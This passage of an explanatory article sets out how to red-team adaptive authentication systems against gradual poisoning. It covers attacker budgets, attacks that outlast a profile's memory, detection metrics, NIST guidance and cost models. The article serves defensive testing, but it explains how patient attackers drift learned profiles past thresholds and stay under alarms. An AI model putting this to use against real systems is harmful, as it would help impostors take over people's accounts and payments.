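| Accepted logins, which make a place or device familiar | Anyone the system accepts, including a colleague at an unlocked computer |
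| Answers to "Was this you?" | Anyone who controls the account |
| Theft and fraud reports | Users, and anyone who can block or delay the reports |
| Complaints about too many requests | Users, and callers who impersonate them |
| Stored experiences used for retraining | Administrators, and intruders on the log server |

A lack of feedback also belongs on the list if the system treats it as success.

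The second step is to specify each attacker's access and budget. "An insider" is too vague to simulate, but a colleague who can use an unlocked phone for five minutes a day over 60 days is specific enough. Running the test with several budgets shows the smallest one at which the attack succeeds, which is more useful than a single pass or fail.

Next, the operator simulates attackers who know the defence. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who got past 13 published defences and recommend designing new attacks for each defence instead of trying only well-known ones. The simulated attacker can be a learning agent that is rewarded for moving the trust score and penalised for setting off an alarm. The operator should also simulate an attacker without inside knowledge, to see which weaknesses require that knowledge to exploit.

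The fourth step is to run the attack for longer than the system's memory. If a profile gives each new sample a weight of 1 per cent, the original data still make up 37 per cent of it after 100 updates and 5 per cent after 300. A test that stopped after 50 updates would mostly examine the original profile. Many systems have several memories, and the test has to outlast the one that changes most slowly. In RLAuth, for example, a place can become familiar long before retraining changes the agent's decisions, so a test that ended before then would show nothing wrong.

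Finally, the operator stops the attack, lets the owner's normal behaviour resume, and measures how long the system takes to return to its earlier decisions. A system that resists an attack well may recover from it slowly. Suppose a profile was built from 100 samples, an attacker has moved it by one radius, and the system still accepts the owner. With a fixed window of 100, the owner needs about 230 samples to bring the profile back to within a tenth of a radius. Unlimited memory makes the profile harder to move, but the owner then needs about 2,450 samples to bring it back as close after the same shift.

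Each run also needs a matching run without an attacker, using the same users and the same random events. Users' behaviour changes even without an attack, so the effect of the attack is the difference between the two runs.

### What to measure

Suppose a colleague uses the ordinary applications on someone else's phone four times a day, hoping that the phone will eventually open the banking application without a PIN. The colleague's trust score there starts at 0.30, and the threshold is 0.50. A test might produce these results:

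| Measurement | Definition | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions needed | Accepted actions before the decision changes | 40 |
| Movement per action | Change in the score divided by accepted actions | 0.005 |
| Time to detection | Time and accepted actions from the start of the attack to the first correct alarm | 15 days, 60 actions |
| False rejections caused by the defence | Rejections of the owner with the defence, minus those without it | 5 per 1,000 sessions |
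| Damage before recovery | Total harm until the system returns to its earlier decisions | 32 banking sessions |

The detector in this example might catch every attacker and still be too slow, because the decision changes 20 actions before the alarm. If the operator then needs three days to restore the system, the colleague gains 12 more sessions, for a total of 32. The number of sessions is a rough measure of harm, since one large transfer may do more harm than all the others together.

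To measure how the score moves, the operator can save a copy of the system after each accepted action and test every copy on the same recorded samples. The copies must not learn from these samples, because that would change the score. If a run ends before an attack is detected, the operator should record the length of the run as the minimum detection time. Leaving such runs out would make detection look faster than it is.

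### Why average accuracy misses a gradual attack

Researchers often test an authenticator by training it on one part of a recording and counting its correct decisions on another. If the authenticator doesn't update itself during the second part, the test can't reveal an attack on its updates.

Even if the system's updates are switched on, a recording contains the same actions whatever the system does, so it can't reproduce a patient attacker who chooses each action according to what the system has just accepted. The operator can still use recordings as a background of normal behaviour by replaying them in chronological order and inserting a simulated attacker who reacts to the system.

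Average accuracy also barely changes when an attack causes only a few errors. If a system makes 95,000 correct decisions out of 100,000 and an attack adds 32 errors, its accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 94.97 per cent. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning that makes a model worse at everything usually shows up in standard performance figures, whereas targeted poisoning changes the model's output for only a few samples. The operator therefore has to report results separately for the decisions an attacker would want to change.

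The correct answers must also come from outside the system, not from its own familiarity score, as they appear to in RLAuth's evaluation.

Khadka and Das (2026) similarly warn in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* that a payment system may appear secure when a test treats each decision separately, yet remain vulnerable to an attacker who gradually works out its threshold or commits many small frauds.

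### What a clean result proves

If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, the probability of 300 failures in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The test therefore rules out rates above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. For n independent attempts without a success, the upper limit at the same confidence level is roughly 3/n.

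In a gradual attack, one trial is the entire attempt, from the first accepted action to the end of the run, so a simulated attacker who submits 300 samples to one profile has completed one trial. Repeated attempts by the same attacker aren't independent either, because an attacker who imitates poorly will probably fail every time. The table gives upper limits on the success rate. The rows with repeated attempts cautiously assume that all attempts by the same attacker have the same outcome.

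| Attempts | Different attackers | Successes | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

The true limit for 30 attackers with ten attempts each is between 1 and 9.5 per cent, depending on how similar each attacker's attempts are. Testers can't measure that similarity if no attempt succeeds, so the number of attackers is the safer basis for the calculation. A thousand simulated attacks on one person's profile also provide little evidence about other people's profiles.

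Detecting a small increase in false rejections also requires a large test. An operator needs about 20,000 independent sessions with the defence, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 3.5 per cent. Running the same recorded sessions through both versions can reduce that number.

These limits apply only to the kind of attacker in the test. If the simulation contains only attackers who move in a straight line towards their goal, even a million failed attacks don't show whether the system resists attackers who vary their direction. The operator can check the simulation with a few attacks on the live system, using test accounts whose feedback never enters the training data, so that the test doesn't poison the system.

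### What official guidance asks for

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which was published in March 2025 as voluntary guidance. They advise developers to control access to training data, clean it before use and record where it came from. They also describe poison forensics, which traces an attack discovered while the system is in use back to the harmful training samples. They call targeted poisoning notoriously difficult to defend against.

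Real poisoning attacks are a reason to test systems after release as well as before it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because users had poisoned it through conversation. Other attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted altered malware samples to the security service VirusTotal. All three attacks relied on the system continuing to learn from new data.

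Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers who propose a defence should try to break it and measure its benefits and drawbacks together. They consider adversarial testing worthwhile because it can make attacks too difficult for some attackers, but warn that it may not be enough for high-stakes systems. Their taxonomy leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written mainly for US federal agencies, make continuous authentication optional and call it session monitoring. An online service may watch for changes in typing rhythm, location, device or patterns of use. If it detects possible fraud, the guidelines recommend that it ask the user to authenticate again, end the session or alert its staff.

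Under these rules, behavioural signals can't replace a login. A service may use biometrics, including typing rhythm, for authentication only together with a physical authenticator, such as a security key. A session also can't have a higher level of assurance than the login that started it, so an authenticator that raised trust for good behaviour couldn't raise it above that level.

The guidelines require a biometric system to accept no more than one in 10,000 impostors, but this limit applies only to impostors who make no effort to imitate the user. NIST cites the lack of protection against active impersonation as one reason for restricting biometrics. Face recognition must also include a check for photographs, masks and similar tricks, and tests should show that fewer than 7 per cent of such attacks succeed. By the calculation above, 42 independent attacks without a success would support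 the 7 per cent figure, while supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 such attacks.

Biometric systems may update a user's profile to follow natural changes. The operator must set a time limit for this adaptation, but the rule doesn't limit how much the profile may change. In the experiment by Lovisotto and colleagues, ten accepted pictures were often enough to add an attacker's face to the profile, which could happen well within most time limits.

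The general volume of NIST's guidelines requires organisations to evaluate their identity systems continuously and to check their fraud detection regularly against new threats. It recommends tracking confirmed, suspected and reported fraud, failed logins and complaints, among other figures. None of the recommended figures measures how much a learned profile or policy has changed, although organisations may add their own. Organisations must also protect their complaint procedures against fraud, which would be especially important if an agent learned from complaints.

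### Putting a price on mistakes

The risk-cost model by Khadka and Das offers a way to compare the results of such tests in money. For each login or payment, the system estimates the probability p that the person is an impostor, then compares the expected costs of three actions:

accept = p × fraud loss

reject = (1 − p) × cost of refusing a customer

challenge = cost of asking + (1 − ρ) × (p × fraud loss + (1 − p) × cost of refusing a customer)

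Suppose a fraud costs $1,000, refusing a customer costs $20, asking for proof costs $1, and the probability ρ that the challenge gives the right answer is 0.95.

| Estimated probability of an impostor | Accept | Challenge | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10.00 | $2.49 | $19.80 |
| 0.1% | $1.00 | $2.05 | $19.98 |

The system would ask for proof when the estimated probability of an attack was 1 per cent and accept without proof when it was 0.1 per cent. The threshold is about 0.21 per cent, so an attacker who built up enough trust to bring the estimate below that would get in without a challenge. The calculation is correct only if the estimated probabilities are accurate, and poisoning undermines their accuracy.

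The model accounts for rare, expensive frauds by adding a multiple of the average loss in the worst cases. If that multiple is 0.1 and the worst cases are the worst 1 per cent, the system in this example keeps requiring proof until the estimate falls below about 0.04 per cent. The attacker has to lower the estimate about five times as far, but the same strategy can still work.

Khadka and Das also choose the policy that performs best under the worst plausible mix of users and attackers, where "plausible" means within a set distance δ of the mix the operator expects. They say this limits the damage from probing and from changes in behaviour, but the limit holds only while the real mix stays within that distance. If the operator keeps updating the expected mix from accepted sessions, an attacker might shift it in small steps, much like a drifting profile. The published algorithm lists δ as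 an input, but no printed step explicitly uses it.

Khadka and Das report no test on live or recorded data and leave the use of real financial data to future work. They suggest estimating ρ from past login records, but an average over all users would be misleading when the attacker is a partner who knows the PIN, because the challenge almost never gives the right answer in that case.

### Testing the safeguards

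A fixed reference profile is a copy of the user's original profile that is never updated, so the system can use it to measure the current profile's total drift. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the reference can be a list of situations in which the agent must ask for proof. The operator checks each update by running the list on a copy of the agent, and blocks the update if any answer has changed to "let pass". The test should include owners whose behaviour really changes, to measure false alarms, and an attacker who was already using the device when the system created the reference.

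The operator can also delay updates and keep earlier versions of the system, which must go back further than the time detection takes. In the banking example, detection takes 15 days, so if the operator keeps only the last 14 daily copies, all of them contain some of the attacker's influence. If the operator restores the policy but the replay memory still contains the attacker's sessions, the agent will learn from them again, so the test should continue through at least one round of retraining after the restoration.

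NIST's rules limit this safeguard for biometric profiles. Operators must erase samples as soon as they have used them for an update, so they can't later remove an attacker's samples and recalculate the profile. They could still return to the clean original enrolment profile, which the rule doesn't appear to cover.

The last safeguard is to require independent proof, such as a PIN or security key, before the system raises its trust in a person or place. A test should include attackers who lack this proof, attackers who have it, and attackers who can block or falsify its result on the way to the learner. It should also count how many extra times the owner is asked for proof. Testing the system with each safeguard switched off in turn shows which ones provide the protection. For example, if a PIN stops every simulated thief, testers might not notice that the reference profile doesn't work at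 all until an attacker knows the PIN.
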